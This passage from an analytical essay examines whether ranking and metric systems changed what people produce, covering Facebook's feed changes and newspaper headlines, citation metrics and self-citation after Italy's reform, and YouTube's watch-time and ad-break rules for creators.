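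Earlier research had linked many of these features to clickbait or to higher click rates. Nickl and colleagues think it reasonable to see the trend as an adaptation to the web, but they decline to infer a cause. Their statistical models relate each feature only to the year of publication, and many things changed over those years. Web pages removed the space limits that had kept print headlines short, written language became more informal, and headline writers could copy one another. The researchers could not isolate the other features by controlling for length, because adding a pronoun makes a headline longer and a longer headline has more room for pronouns. They also cite a study in which journalists who rewrote headlines for an online audience made them longer, although length had no effect on clicks, so those journalists may have been following a fashion.

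### Upworthy's rise and fall

The website Upworthy shows a closer link between a ranking rule and a style of writing. When Facebook's feed favoured posts that attracted many clicks, Upworthy wrote long, chatty headlines that held back the point of the story. One described a librarian who refused to lend a child books because of his skin colour, and ended "That Backfired For Her." Its posts flooded Facebook in 2013. Facebook then gave more weight to other signals, such as comments, shares and time spent reading. Upworthy's posts became less visible and its business faltered.

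Upworthy's decline may be a case of selection rather than editors changing their minds. The style also did not work for every outlet. *How-to Present News on Social Media* (Park, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) studied how eight American and British outlets reworded their headlines for Twitter in 2018. Clickbait wording increased engagement for half of them and reduced it for some of the others.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

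In January 2018, Facebook announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that its feed would favour posts from friends and family and posts that started conversations. The company warned publishers that their reach and traffic might fall.

Facebook used a points system to measure the "meaningful social interactions" it wanted to encourage, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Hagey and Horwitz. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how closely the people involved were connected. The company had a commercial motive as well as its stated concern for users' well-being, because comments, likes and reshares had all declined during 2017.

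In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook to complain that its new ranking system rewarded divisive posts. His example was the BuzzFeed list "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook had counted every comment as significant, the comments alone would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching people, and Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

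BuzzFeed also had a commercial reason to complain. Its traffic was 13 per cent lower in the first half of 2018 than in the previous six months, though this does not show how much of the fall Facebook caused. In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) compared visits from Facebook to 136 news sites with visits from Twitter, which had not changed its ranking. They found no measurable loss from the January change, but their data ended in March and the margin of error includes a fall of almost a fifth.

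Chiou and Tucker did find an effect from a less famous change. In December 2017, Facebook demoted "engagement bait", meaning posts that ask people to like, share or vote. Visits from Facebook to news sites fell by an estimated 14 per cent relative to Twitter, although the estimate is just short of statistical significance. The newest sites lost the most. Sites that scored well on search optimisation appeared to recover within a month, while the others did not. Chiou and Tucker suggest that the sites that recovered found other ways to attract visitors, or ways to game the new rule. But they did not examine the posts themselves, so this is only indirect evidence that publishers changed what they wrote.

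### What the political parties told Facebook

The strongest claims about changed output came from political parties. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with European parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook, according to the documents Hagey and Horwitz describe.

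Changing policy would go well beyond changing how it is presented. The Spanish comment still fits strategic adaptation closely, because the speakers disapproved of the tactic they were using. Many of the parties, including some that had become more negative, told Facebook they worried about the long-term effects on democracy.

This testimony is worth taking seriously because the parties were admitting to something unflattering, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Facebook's data scientists also concluded that publishers and parties were turning towards outrage. But a party that has decided to attack its opponents may find it convenient to blame an algorithm. The 80 per cent figure was a team's estimate of its own output, and Hagey and Horwitz don't name the Polish party or any policy that a party changed.

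Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics company Sotrender, checked part of the Polish account by examining the Facebook pages of Poland's main parties, according to a *Washington Post* report republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). He found that negative posts became more likely to attract many shares after 2018. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost power and before the ranking changed. The governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018.

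Batorski's results do not disprove the testimony. The team that Facebook interviewed may have belonged to another party. The analysis also covered only official pages, while much of the fighting took place on unaffiliated ones, and Law and Justice's main page did not carry the attacks on LGBT "ideology" that featured in its recent campaigns. But the results do show why a party's account of its own motives needs checking against its posts, since an election defeat can make a party angrier even without Facebook's influence.

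Polish politics on Facebook could also have become more extreme because an angrier new party succeeded, even if the older parties did not change. The far-right Confederation party formed in late 2018, after the ranking change, and won 7 per cent of the vote a year later. Its social media chief, Tomasz Grabarczyk, attributed about 70 per cent of that success to Facebook and said, "I think we are good with emotional messages."

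Engagement data cannot show whether publishers and parties changed their output, because they record only how readers responded. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) cites figures from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that stories on abortion, religion and guns did well after the change, and that anger was the most common emoji reaction to political stories. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local American parties, which found that shares of Republican posts doubled relative to shares of Democratic ones, although the Democrats posted more often. Readers could have produced both results even if publishers and parties had not changed what they wrote.

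### Two headlines for one article

To measure a change in output, a researcher needs to know what a publisher would have written without the ranking. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, found a good substitute in print headlines. American newspapers often give an article one headline in print and another online, and only the online headline competes in Facebook's feed. Shen matched the print and online versions of articles from eleven large newspapers between 2017 and 2024 by comparing their opening text, then linked them to the newspapers' Facebook posts.

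Shen scored each headline for slant by checking whether its phrases were more common in the speeches of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. One *New York Times* post, "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act", scored −7.17, which is strongly Democratic. The print headline, which described a plan for "Dismantling the Care Act", scored zero. The difference presumably comes from the phrase "Affordable Care Act", which is the law's name, and some readers would find "dismantling" the more loaded word. The score therefore measures party vocabulary, which is only a rough guide to bias.

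Online headlines were, on average, more negative than print ones and used more Democratic language, although the *Wall Street Journal*'s online headlines leaned more Republican than its print ones. These differences alone do not show that Facebook was responsible, since newspapers may have written for a different audience online.

### The July 2022 announcement

Shen therefore looked for a moment when Facebook's incentives changed and readers' tastes probably did not. On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced in an update to Stepanov and Gupta's *Political Content in Feeds* (2021) that it had reduced the weight of comments and shares in ranking political posts worldwide. Newspapers did not choose the date, so Shen could treat the announcement as a quasi-experiment, in which an outside event replaces random assignment.

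The announcement should have mattered most for political stories. Shen had no record of which stories Facebook classed as political, and used the strength of the print headline's slant as a stand-in. Shen measured how much the slant of each Facebook post differed from that of its print headline, then estimated how quickly this difference grew as the print headline became more slanted. The estimate adjusted for lasting differences between newspapers and for events that affected them all on the same day.

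In the three weeks before the announcement, each extra point of print slant went with an extra 0.714 points of distance between the two versions. In the three weeks afterwards, that figure fell by 0.304 to 0.410. Before the announcement, the Facebook post for a story whose print headline had a slant of two points would typically have been about 1.4 points further from the print version than a neutral story's post was. Afterwards, it would have been about 0.8 points further.

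The standard error of the change was 0.088, less than a third of the estimate. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the 3,202 posts came from at most eleven newspapers, and the usual correction for similarities among posts from the same newspaper works poorly with so few newspapers. Shen found smaller but significant effects when comparing two or four weeks on each side of the announcement. Tests using dates when Facebook had announced nothing found no significant effect.

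Average views per post fell by about 27 per cent, from roughly 100,000 to 73,000, while the share of viewers who commented on or shared a post hardly changed. This suggests that Facebook was showing the posts to fewer people and that those who saw them were as interested as before. Newspapers posted as often as before, and the emotional tone of their posts did not move closer to print, so the adjustment seems to have been specific to political language.

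Posts that moved closer to the print headline did not necessarily become less slanted. Before the announcement, each extra point of slant in the print headline went with 0.34 extra points in the Facebook post. Afterwards, it went with about 0.63, so posts about stories with partisan print headlines were reproducing more of that partisan language. These figures support Shen's explanation that rewriting a headline for Facebook takes effort, and that editors had less reason to do it once political posts reached fewer people. They give less support to Shen's description of newspapers as having moderated their framing.

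It is hard to assign Facebook's change a single date. Facebook had been testing ways to reduce political content since February 2021, and in May 2022 it said it was expanding the tests. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) tracked reactions to posts by 40 American news organisations. They found a sharp fall beginning around April 2022, but no separate break in July. According to The Washington Times (2023), Facebook's parent company, Meta, had also tried demoting "sensitive" topics more harshly before choosing a gradual approach by the summer of 2022.

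Facebook also announced a redesign in the same week as the July change. CJR's *Will Facebook changes leave news media out in the cold?* (2022) describes a plan to fill the main feed with recommended posts from anywhere and move friends' posts to a separate page. Editors may therefore have been reacting to the political announcement, the redesign, or months of declining reach. Any of these reactions would still be a response to what Facebook rewarded. A summer lull in political news could also explain the shift without any response to Facebook, but Shen's tests with other dates make this less likely, though they don't rule it out.

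### Where the 90 per cent comes from

Shen also estimated that Facebook's ranking caused about 90 per cent of the slant that newspapers added online. The estimate comes from a mathematical model, so it depends on much stronger assumptions than the headline comparison does.

In the model, newspapers decide whether to push each post to the left, push it to the right or keep the print version's slant. An algorithm then selects which post to show each user, and the user decides whether to comment on it or share it. Users prefer posts that match their own politics, but they also respond to surprises, such as a conservative headline from the *New York Times*. The algorithm can favour matching or surprising posts regardless of predicted engagement, and it can also favour posts that users are likely to engage with.

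Shen attributed views to the algorithm and engagement after viewing to users. By this measure, Facebook's ranking before mid-2022 made slant about three times as rewarding as users' preferences alone would have. The newspapers' choices were consistent with seeking more views, and there was no clear sign that they valued comments or shares in themselves.

Shen then recalculated what newspapers would do if the algorithm had no preference of its own for matching and surprising posts, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In this simulation, added slant fell by 90.28 per cent of the amount it would fall if neither users nor the algorithm responded to slant at all, which is the largest reduction possible in the model. Some added slant would remain even then, because the model includes random variation in editors' choices.

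Suppose the newspapers had added 10 units of slant beyond what was already in their print headlines, and 4 of those units would remain even if nobody responded to slant. At most 6 units could then be removed, and the algorithm's preference would account for about 5.4 of them. That is 90 per cent of the removable slant but only 54 per cent of all the added slant.

The assumption about views is the most questionable. Users help determine how many views a post gets, because they choose which pages to follow and share posts with their friends, but the model attributes their influence to the algorithm. Important political events could also bias the model's results, since they attract readers and fill headlines with party language at the same time.

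Part of the result follows from how the model is built. In the model, newspapers want only views and the algorithm alone determines how many views each gets, so an algorithm that ignored slant and engagement would remove every reason to add slant. The model therefore gives a reduction of 100 per cent in that case. This makes the estimates better evidence that Facebook's ranking influenced headlines than of how large that influence was. They also cannot show whether the newspapers' goals had changed, because the model assumes that each newspaper's goals stayed the same.

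### A tactic that newspapers could drop

The speed of the newspapers' response is better evidence about their goals. If editors had come to believe that Facebook's style made better headlines, they would have had little reason to drop it within three weeks, so the partial return to print wording looks like strategic adaptation. The remaining gap could reflect habit, or rewards from other places where newspapers compete for readers, such as Google and Twitter.

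The print headlines support this interpretation. While newspapers were rewriting headlines for Facebook, they were also writing headlines for the print edition, which Facebook did not rank. They were therefore still using a separate standard every day, and could return to it by copying the print headline. A website with no print edition would not have had that option.

However, different people may have applied the two standards. The *New York Times* appointed its first social media editor in 2009, and other large newspapers later created similar jobs. A social media editor might sincerely have preferred the Facebook version and stopped writing it only because the newspaper wanted them to spend the time on something else. The newspaper would then have adapted strategically, even though one of its employees had internalised the feed's standard.

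Print was also an imperfect baseline. Facebook did not rank it, but the editors who wrote print headlines worked in newsrooms full of audience data and may have picked up some of the same habits over the years. If print and online headlines had changed in the same way, the difference between them would have stayed the same, and Shen's method would have missed the change. The method would also miss any change in which stories a newspaper chose to cover, because it compares two versions of an article the newspaper had already decided to publish.

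## Have citation metrics changed what researchers try to do?

Newspapers could drop Facebook's style quickly because they were still writing print headlines every day. Researchers have no equivalent of the print edition, because nearly everything they publish enters the same databases. Their citation counts also stay with them when they change jobs. Unlike a law school's rank, a citation record belongs to one person, so a scientist may find it harder to see a poor number as someone else's responsibility.

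### The impact factor and the h-index

The journal impact factor is the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive in a year. The 2025 figure is the number of citations that year to items the journal published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of citable articles among them. A journal with 250 citable articles and 1,000 citations has an impact factor of 4. This average is a poor guide to any one article. If one article received 500 of the citations, the other 249 averaged about two each.

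The h-index, which rates individual researchers, is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Suppose a biologist's papers have 50, 18, 9, 6, 5, 3 and 0 citations. Five of them have at least five citations, but only four have at least six, so the h-index is 5. Another 400 citations to the top paper would leave it unchanged. One more citation to the fifth paper and three more to the sixth would raise it to 6, and the biologist could supply all four by citing those papers in their next three articles.

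Both numbers affect careers, as do plain counts of papers. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites a study of junior evolutionary biologists hired by the French research organisation CNRS. Those hired in 2005 had published 12.5 papers on average, and those hired in 2013 had published 22. The paper also quotes the scientist Terry McGlynn, who had sat on several hiring committees: "I don't remember anybody looking at anybody's papers." A journal editor quoted in *Accounting for Impact?* (Rushforth and de Rijcke, 2015) says that committees in biomedicine often use the impact factor to decide on recruitment, tenure and grants. In 2012, some biomedical researchers and editors launched a declaration against the practice.

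Italy went further and wrote bibliometric thresholds into law. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) describes a reform that made a national qualification compulsory for anyone seeking a post or promotion as a professor. Candidates in the sciences have to pass two of three thresholds, for their number of articles, citations and h-index, before a committee of five decides whether they qualify. The evaluation agency initially set each threshold at the median for people who already held the post. It counts self-citations, so candidates can raise both their citation count and their h-index by citing themselves.

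### More papers, more authors, fewer pages

If researchers write to improve their metrics, the effects should show in what they publish. Fire and Guestrin looked for these effects in a database of more than 120 million papers (*Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, 2018). The average paper shrank from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014. Among papers with at least five references, the average number of authors rose from 1.41 in 1900 to 4.51 in 2014. The share of papers that cited their own authors' earlier work rose from 3.67 per cent in 1950 to 8.29 per cent in 2014. Researchers who started in 1950 published an average of 1.55 papers in their first ten years, compared with 4.05 for those who started in 2000.

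Researchers can raise a metric without improving any research. For example, if three chemists each write one paper and add the other two as authors, each has three publications instead of one, but there are still only three papers.

Fire and Guestrin attribute the trends to Goodhart's law, but they don't compare behavior before and after a rule change, and other explanations are plausible. Many experiments now need more people. The paper that reported gravitational waves had over 1,000 authors because the team had built and run enormous detectors. Some of the trends also began before the metrics existed. Titles grew from an average of 8.7 words in 1900 to 11.8 in 2014, but the impact factor dates only from the 1950s and the h-index from 2005.

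Surveys by Fong and Wilhite, summarised by Fire and Guestrin, give better evidence about motives. Over 12,000 responses from scholars in 18 disciplines showed that misattributed credit was widespread in papers and grant proposals. Most scholars disapproved of manipulating metrics in this way, but many felt under pressure to take part. Others said it was "just the way the game is played". This is strategic adaptation, and the scholars who disapproved of it still had their own standard for judging it.

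### Self-citation after Italy's reform

The Italian case, unlike the global trends, includes a reform that changed the rules. Baccini and colleagues wanted to detect self-citation and also citation clubs, whose members agree to cite one another. Each member's own self-citation rate looks normal, so the researchers counted citations by country. They calculated the percentage of citations to a country's papers that came from papers with at least one author in the same country, which they call "inwardness".

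This figure was 20.6 per cent for Italian papers published in 2000 and 30.7 per cent for those published in 2016. It rose in all 11 rich countries that Baccini and colleagues compared, and until 2008 Italy kept pace with the others. Between 2008 and 2016, Italy's figure rose by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 5.5 in Germany and an average of 4.0. Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 research fields.

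The acceleration appears around 2010, slightly before the new rules came in. The rules could still help explain it, because the figures are grouped by the cited paper's publication date. An engineer who cited a 2009 paper in 2012 to prepare for promotion would have raised the figure for 2009.

International collaboration could also increase inwardness. If Italian and French researchers write a paper together, later citations to it from either country count as domestic for both. But Italian collaboration remained low and showed no unusual rise. Italians might also have moved into narrower topics that mainly interested other Italians. Baccini and colleagues have no direct evidence against this, but think it implausible that so many fields would have narrowed at once, in one country, just as the rules changed. A simpler possibility is that Italians wrote more papers, which the thresholds also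 rewarded. A larger Italian literature would contain more citations to Italian work.

Two studies that Baccini and colleagues describe give some evidence of who changed their behaviour, which national totals cannot show. Seeber and colleagues examined four research areas and found that self-citation rose significantly among scientists who still needed to meet the thresholds. Scarpa and colleagues found that self-citation in Italian engineering peaked in 2013, the year of the qualification's second round. Both findings suggest that researchers cited themselves more when they had something to gain.

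D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, reply that the problem is rare among Italy's best scientists. Of the 2,303 Italians on a list of about 100,000 of the world's most-cited researchers in 2017, only 48 (2.1 per cent) had cited themselves at least as often as others had cited them. The share was still higher than in Germany (0.5 per cent) or the United States (0.2 per cent). D'Antuono and Ciavarella suggest that any gaming happens mostly among less-cited researchers. This is compatible with the other findings, because the people with a reason to add citations are those just below an Italian median, which the world's most-cited scientists have little trouble reaching.

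### Universities in the world rankings

Universities also gain when their staff are cited. The three dominant world rankings are Shanghai's Academic Ranking of World Universities and the lists published by Quacquarelli Symonds (QS) and *Times Higher Education*. *Mis-Measuring Our Universities* (Gadd, 2021) cites a statistical analysis which found that success in world rankings depends mainly on citations and reputation. Teaching is a main purpose of every university, but it is hard to measure across countries, and rankers use weak proxies such as the number of staff per student.

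Some universities have responded much as the law schools did, by spending more on marketing and encouraging sympathetic academics to answer reputation surveys. Gadd gives examples of universities that dismissed researchers for not publishing in highly cited journals, or recruited only from a commercial list of highly cited scientists. Some have paid to have their name appear on highly cited papers by people who work elsewhere. Gadd's article is an opinion piece that collects such cases without estimating how common they are.

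Individuals can also buy credit for papers from paper mills, businesses that produce papers, often with invented data, and sell places on the author list. Inflating citations can cost even less. In an experiment described by Smaldino and McElreath, researchers wrote six fake papers under an invented name, filled them with citations to their own work and posted them on a university server. Google Scholar indexed the papers, and the researchers' h-indexes rose dramatically.

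Organised fraud can badly damage a scientific literature, but that damage is not necessarily evidence that any scientist's goals have changed. A hospital doctor who buys the one publication they need for promotion may never have wanted to do research. Paper mills may add papers by people who have no interest in finding anything out, while everyone else works as before.

Governments have been more open about wanting their universities to rank highly. Russia set out to place five universities in the world's top 100 by 2020, and failed. A ranking created in Moscow now puts six Russian universities in its top 200, while QS and *Times Higher Education* each had one in theirs when Gadd was writing. The Shanghai ranking was created to challenge the dominance of Western universities. Taiwan, China and Japan have also paid for programmes to build "world-class" universities.

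A target of five universities in the top 100 is a change in stated purpose, the kind that is hardest to find in law schools and newsrooms, but it may still be a means to something else. Defenders often argue that rankings help universities in poorer countries win money that their governments would not otherwise have spent on higher education. A rector who believes this may repeat the target to the ministry and spend the money on laboratories the university needed anyway. Gadd objects that the money too often pays for climbing the rankings, and that it goes to a few favoured institutions while the rest fall behind.

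### Judging a project by its likely journal

The closest evidence of internalisation concerns how scientists decide which experiments are worth doing. Adding a few self-citations to a finished paper, by contrast, does not change the research. *Thinking with indicators* (Müller and de Rijcke, 2017) combined three interview and observation projects on life scientists in the Netherlands and Austria. It examined how researchers planned projects, organised the work and decided that a project was finished. At all three points, researchers increasingly judged the worth of their work by how well it was likely to score on metrics. They paid less attention to originality, long-term progress and usefulness to society, or redefined them in terms of those metrics.

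Rushforth and de Rijcke observed and interviewed researchers at two Dutch university medical centres between 2012 and 2014. The head of one cancer laboratory used to require four publications for a doctorate, but changed the requirement to 15 "impact points" after noticing that trainee surgeons were writing minor papers to get through quickly. A student could meet the new requirement with one paper in a journal with an impact factor of 15, but would presumably have needed 15 papers in journals with an impact factor of 1. The laboratory head saw the change as a way of encouraging quality.

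The same person used likely impact to allocate work. When a student's project was "never going to be high impact", the choice was to do more experiments or to publish it as it stood in a lesser journal and free the student for more promising projects. In a cell biology group, a professor asked two doctoral students what their unfinished paper was worth. One student proposed, "Let's go for a seven", if they could describe a particular marker well enough. The student meant a journal with an impact factor of about 7.

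Impact factors can carry useful information. The cancer researchers believed that journals with high impact factors demanded an explanation of how a biological process worked, while lesser journals would accept a description. If that is right, aiming for high-impact journals pushed them towards more thorough work. They also had a practical reason to aim for those journals, because the laboratory head thought nobody would award a grant for four papers in minor ones.

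One exchange is harder to explain by money alone. A cell biology student said that papers in the prestigious journal *Cell* were "not that good" and no different from the group's own. The professor replied that the quality of the data made the difference, then added, "The message now is always the impact factor." This looks like what Nguyen calls application capture, in which people still talk about "quality" but use the metric to decide which papers have it. The student, however, was still judging papers by reading them.

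The medical statisticians at the same centres judged journals by a different standard. In their field, a journal with an impact factor of just over 2 could be among the best. Six statistics journals rejected a paper by one doctoral student and her supervisor, who then sent it to a general journal as a last resort. They regarded this as a step down, even though the general journal's impact factor was almost twice as high. Yet when the statisticians advised clinicians on medical studies, they followed their clients' priorities, and one described how they would "slide down the impact factors" until a journal accepted the paper. They could use the metric in one job and largely ignore it in another, which suggests that they, at least, controlled how much it influenced them.

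Interviews in Austria between 2007 and 2009 suggest that researchers' standards narrow as their careers advance. Fochler, Felt and Müller (2016), in *Unsustainable Growth, Hyper-Competition, and Worth in Life Science Research*, compared 16 doctoral students with 16 postdocs, who have a doctorate but usually no permanent job. Students valued colleagues who helped one another, projects that fascinated them, methods they could use later and research that might cure diseases. Some deliberately chose projects that might never produce a paper. Postdocs based their decisions mainly on individual productivity.

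Fochler and colleagues interviewed different people at each stage, so their study doesn't establish that scientists lose their other values between the two. Many of the students were considering careers outside universities, and those who cared least about publishing may have left. Those who stayed were competing for scarce permanent jobs, which gave them stronger reasons to put publications first whatever else they valued. The postdocs also spoke more explicitly than the students about the conflict between collective work and personal output, which suggests they still recognized the value of both.

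The three Dutch and Austrian studies are also less independent than they appear. Müller and de Rijcke wrote one together and each co-wrote one of the others, and all three concern the life sciences, where impact factors matter more than usual. The studies are good evidence that some scientists judge their own work partly by metrics, but they do not establish how many do, or whether those scientists would continue if grants and jobs stopped depending on metrics.

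### How poor methods can spread without anyone choosing them

Metrics could also change science through selection. Smaldino and McElreath built a computer model to test whether research methods could get worse even if every scientist were honest and nobody responded to incentives.

The model contains 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each laboratory has an effort level, e, between 1 and 100, for how rigorous its methods are. Rigour takes time, so the chance that a laboratory starts a new study in a given round is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e). Each laboratory also has a power, W, which is its chance of getting a positive result when a hypothesis is true. When the hypothesis is false, that chance is W ÷ (1 + (1 − W) × e), so more effort means fewer false positives. Laboratories can always publish a positive result on a new hypothesis, but can never publish a negative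 one.

Two hypothetical laboratories both have a power of 0.8. The careful one has an effort of 75, which gives it a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. In 100 rounds it completes about 62 studies and publishes about eight positive results, of which three are false. The hasty one has an effort of 15, which gives it a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. It completes about 76 studies in the same period and publishes about 20 positive results, of which 14 are false. The hasty laboratory has two and a half times as many publications, and a reader could not tell why from its publication list.

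After each round, the model closes the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories. It then picks ten at random again and copies the one with the best publication record, much as a successful professor's students might set up laboratories of their own. The new laboratory inherits its parent's methods, sometimes with a small random change. No laboratory ever revises its own methods, yet over many rounds average effort falls close to its minimum, and most published findings are false.

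Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's studies, and set the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the reward for a publication. Effort still collapsed. Requiring half of all studies to be replications slowed the decline but did not stop it. Careful laboratories could do better on average under these rules, but some hasty ones escaped detection by luck and had the longest publication lists of all, so they were the ones copied in the model.

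The model shows that this process is possible, but there is less evidence that it has happened. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved even though the psychologist Jacob Cohen had drawn attention to the problem in 1962. Selection would explain why decades of advice failed. But the model predicts that methods will deteriorate, whereas power was low throughout, and tight budgets could also have kept studies small. The model also leaves out committees that read the papers, though Smaldino and McElreath accept that many committees do.

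They believe that most scientists have internalised norms of honesty and are trying to discover the truth. In the model, a young researcher might learn hasty methods from an admired supervisor and sincerely believe that they are good science. The field would then produce what the metric rewards even though its members still wanted to discover the truth. Asking them about their goals would not reveal the problem.

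### Did metrics curb favouritism?

The best argument for metrics is that they replaced private judgement, which allowed professors to promote their protégés and left candidates without connections no numbers to support their case. This argument is particularly strong in Italy, where professors were notorious for steering jobs to their own followers. Supporters also argue that citation measures are more objective than colleagues' opinions and that they raise the quantity and quality of research.

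The Italian thresholds make it harder for patrons to promote someone who has published almost nothing, and committee members have to pass thresholds themselves. But the thresholds only determine who may be considered. A national committee still chooses among those who pass, and a university committee chooses again when it hires, so a patron with several qualified followers keeps much of the old freedom. Patrons can also help followers qualify by adding them to papers or citing their work. The thresholds also give people a new reason to join citation clubs, which are a form of favouritism.

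D'Antuono and Ciavarella argue that the evaluations worked. They point out that 2,065 Italians appeared on a list of the most-cited scientists over their careers, and 2,303 on the list for 2017 alone. The other five countries they examined all had fewer scientists on the 2017 list than on the career list, and Japan had 21 per cent fewer. This is encouraging for Italian research, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reform, because the career list covers 22 years that include the first years of the new system. D'Antuono and Ciavarella also mention that Italian papers had overtaken American ones on one measure of citation impact by 2012, when the thresholds had only just been introduced.

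Citation totals also don't show who got the jobs. In the United States, where publication records count heavily in hiring, graduates of a few elite universities fill most new tenure-track posts, according to research cited by Smaldino and McElreath. Committees may be favouring famous universities, or those graduates may have published more. A direct test of the Italian reform would take candidates with similar records and compare how often committees promoted their members' former students and co-authors before and after 2011.

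## What did YouTube's ranking and payment rules do to creators?

YouTube's video creators have to guess at much of what its ranking rewards, whereas Italian scientists could look up the thresholds they had to pass. The site's payment rules are easier to understand, and their effects on videos are easier to trace.

### From views to minutes

Before 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted many views. A creator could do well with a misleading title or a revealing thumbnail, even if most people left within seconds. In 2012, YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching. In a blog post, the company said it now considered how much time a viewer would go on to spend on the site, including on later videos.

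YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with the videos they found, but watch time is still a proxy, because someone can watch for three hours and regret it. The company also had commercial reasons for the change. The average household watched several hours of television a day, and YouTube wanted more of that time and the revenue it would bring.

Creators quickly formed theories about the new system. Some made their videos shorter to raise their retention rate, the share of a video that the average viewer watches. Others made them longer, assuming that people would spend more minutes watching longer videos. YouTube told both groups that these tactics might backfire.

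Suppose, for example, that a cook posts a ten-minute video and viewers watch five minutes of it, a retention rate of 50 per cent. The cook cuts the video to five minutes and viewers watch four, so retention rises to 80 per cent, but each viewer spends a minute less on it. Under the new system, the short version would do better only if it led people to watch more afterwards, such as another recipe video.

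Some creators had therefore reshaped their work for a ranking that didn't exist. Creators adapt to what they believe the ranking rewards, so their videos may not change in the same way as the formula. YouTube's post doesn't give the number of people who made these mistakes, but guessing how the ranking works is still a large part of the job. *Learning the algorithm* (2026), an article about YouTube creators, describes their extensive efforts to work out how to be seen, and notes that earlier research has documented many folk theories about the algorithm.

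YouTube advised creators to "simply continue making the great videos your audience loves". In the same post, it promised them as much data on watch time as they already had on views. YouTube kept its ranking formula secret from creators, as Google did from journalists, but creators could judge their videos by the numbers on their dashboards.

### Two creators and a hundred viewers

Changing how creators are measured can alter what they make without altering what they want. Suppose 60 people watch only videos on topic A, and 40 watch only videos on topic B. They watch a video on topic A for ten minutes and a video on topic B for two. Two creators each choose one topic, and if they choose the same one, they split its audience equally.

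| Creators' choices | Views | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 30 each | 300 each |
| One chooses A, the other B | 60 for A, 40 for B | 600 for A, 80 for B |
| Both choose B | 20 each | 40 each |

If the platform counts views, one creator will serve topic B, because it brings 40 views, while splitting topic A's 60 would bring only 30. If the platform counts minutes, both will choose topic A, because splitting it brings each of them 300 minutes, while topic B would bring only 80. The 40 people who like topic B then have nothing to watch. Both creators want the largest possible score before and after the change.

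*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) uses an "exposure game" to predict what creators will make. In a much simplified version of the game, the platform describes each viewer and each video by a list of numbers, and scores how well the two lists match. A viewer's chance of seeing a particular video is e^(score ÷ τ), divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the competing videos. The number τ, called the temperature, controls how evenly the platform spreads its recommendations. If two videos score 1 and 0.5 for a viewer, the better match gets about 99 per cent of the exposure when τ is 0.1, but only about 52 per cent when τ is 5.

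Hron and colleagues show that a high temperature, which spreads views widely, encourages creators to make broadly appealing videos, while a low one leads them to specialise. With views spread widely, a creator can gain a little from everyone by suiting the average viewer slightly better. A creator does better by being the best match for a particular group when the best match takes nearly every view. In some versions of the game, no outcome is stable if each creator makes a single video, because at least one creator can always gain by switching to a different one.

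The model assumes that creators know everything about the competition and can place their videos exactly where they want them. Hron and colleagues call full control perhaps their least realistic assumption, and the people who shortened their videos by mistake illustrate the problem. The model fits professional creators best, because they have detailed audience data and a strong financial reason to keep experimenting. Like Shen's model of newspapers, it takes the creators' goal as given.

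### The ten-minute rule

YouTube's payment rules are separate from its ranking, but creators have to satisfy both. For years, a creator could put one ad break in a video shorter than ten minutes and any number in a longer one. Few people noticed, because the option to add more breaks appeared only as a small extra box when a video was long enough. In November 2015, YouTube launched an editing tool that always showed the option.

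By informal estimates, creators earned three to five dollars per thousand views for each advertisement. At four dollars, a video with 100,000 views would earn $400 with one advertisement and $1,200 with three, if YouTube filled every break and no viewer left early.

*Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2021) treated the launch of the new tool as a quasi-experiment. The main analysis covered 10,599 German channels that carried advertising and whose typical video had been shorter than ten minutes. After the launch, 2,513 of them substantially increased their share of videos ten to fourteen minutes long.

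Comparing these channels directly with the others could mislead, because creators keen on money might both lengthen their videos and copy popular topics. Kerkhof instead used each channel's typical video length before the launch. A creator of nine-minute videos could reach the threshold by adding one minute, while a creator of four-minute videos had to add six. Creators were unlikely to have chosen their earlier lengths with the threshold in mind, since they hadn't known about it.

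Kerkhof classed a video as mainstream if any of its keywords was in the top 1 per cent for views in its category that month. For each extra minute that a channel's videos had previously run, the channel was 2.9 percentage points more likely to switch to longer videos, and its videos were 0.6 points less likely to be mainstream. If the switch caused all of that fall, it made a channel's videos about 20 percentage points less likely to be mainstream (0.6 ÷ 0.029), from a starting level of 45 per cent.

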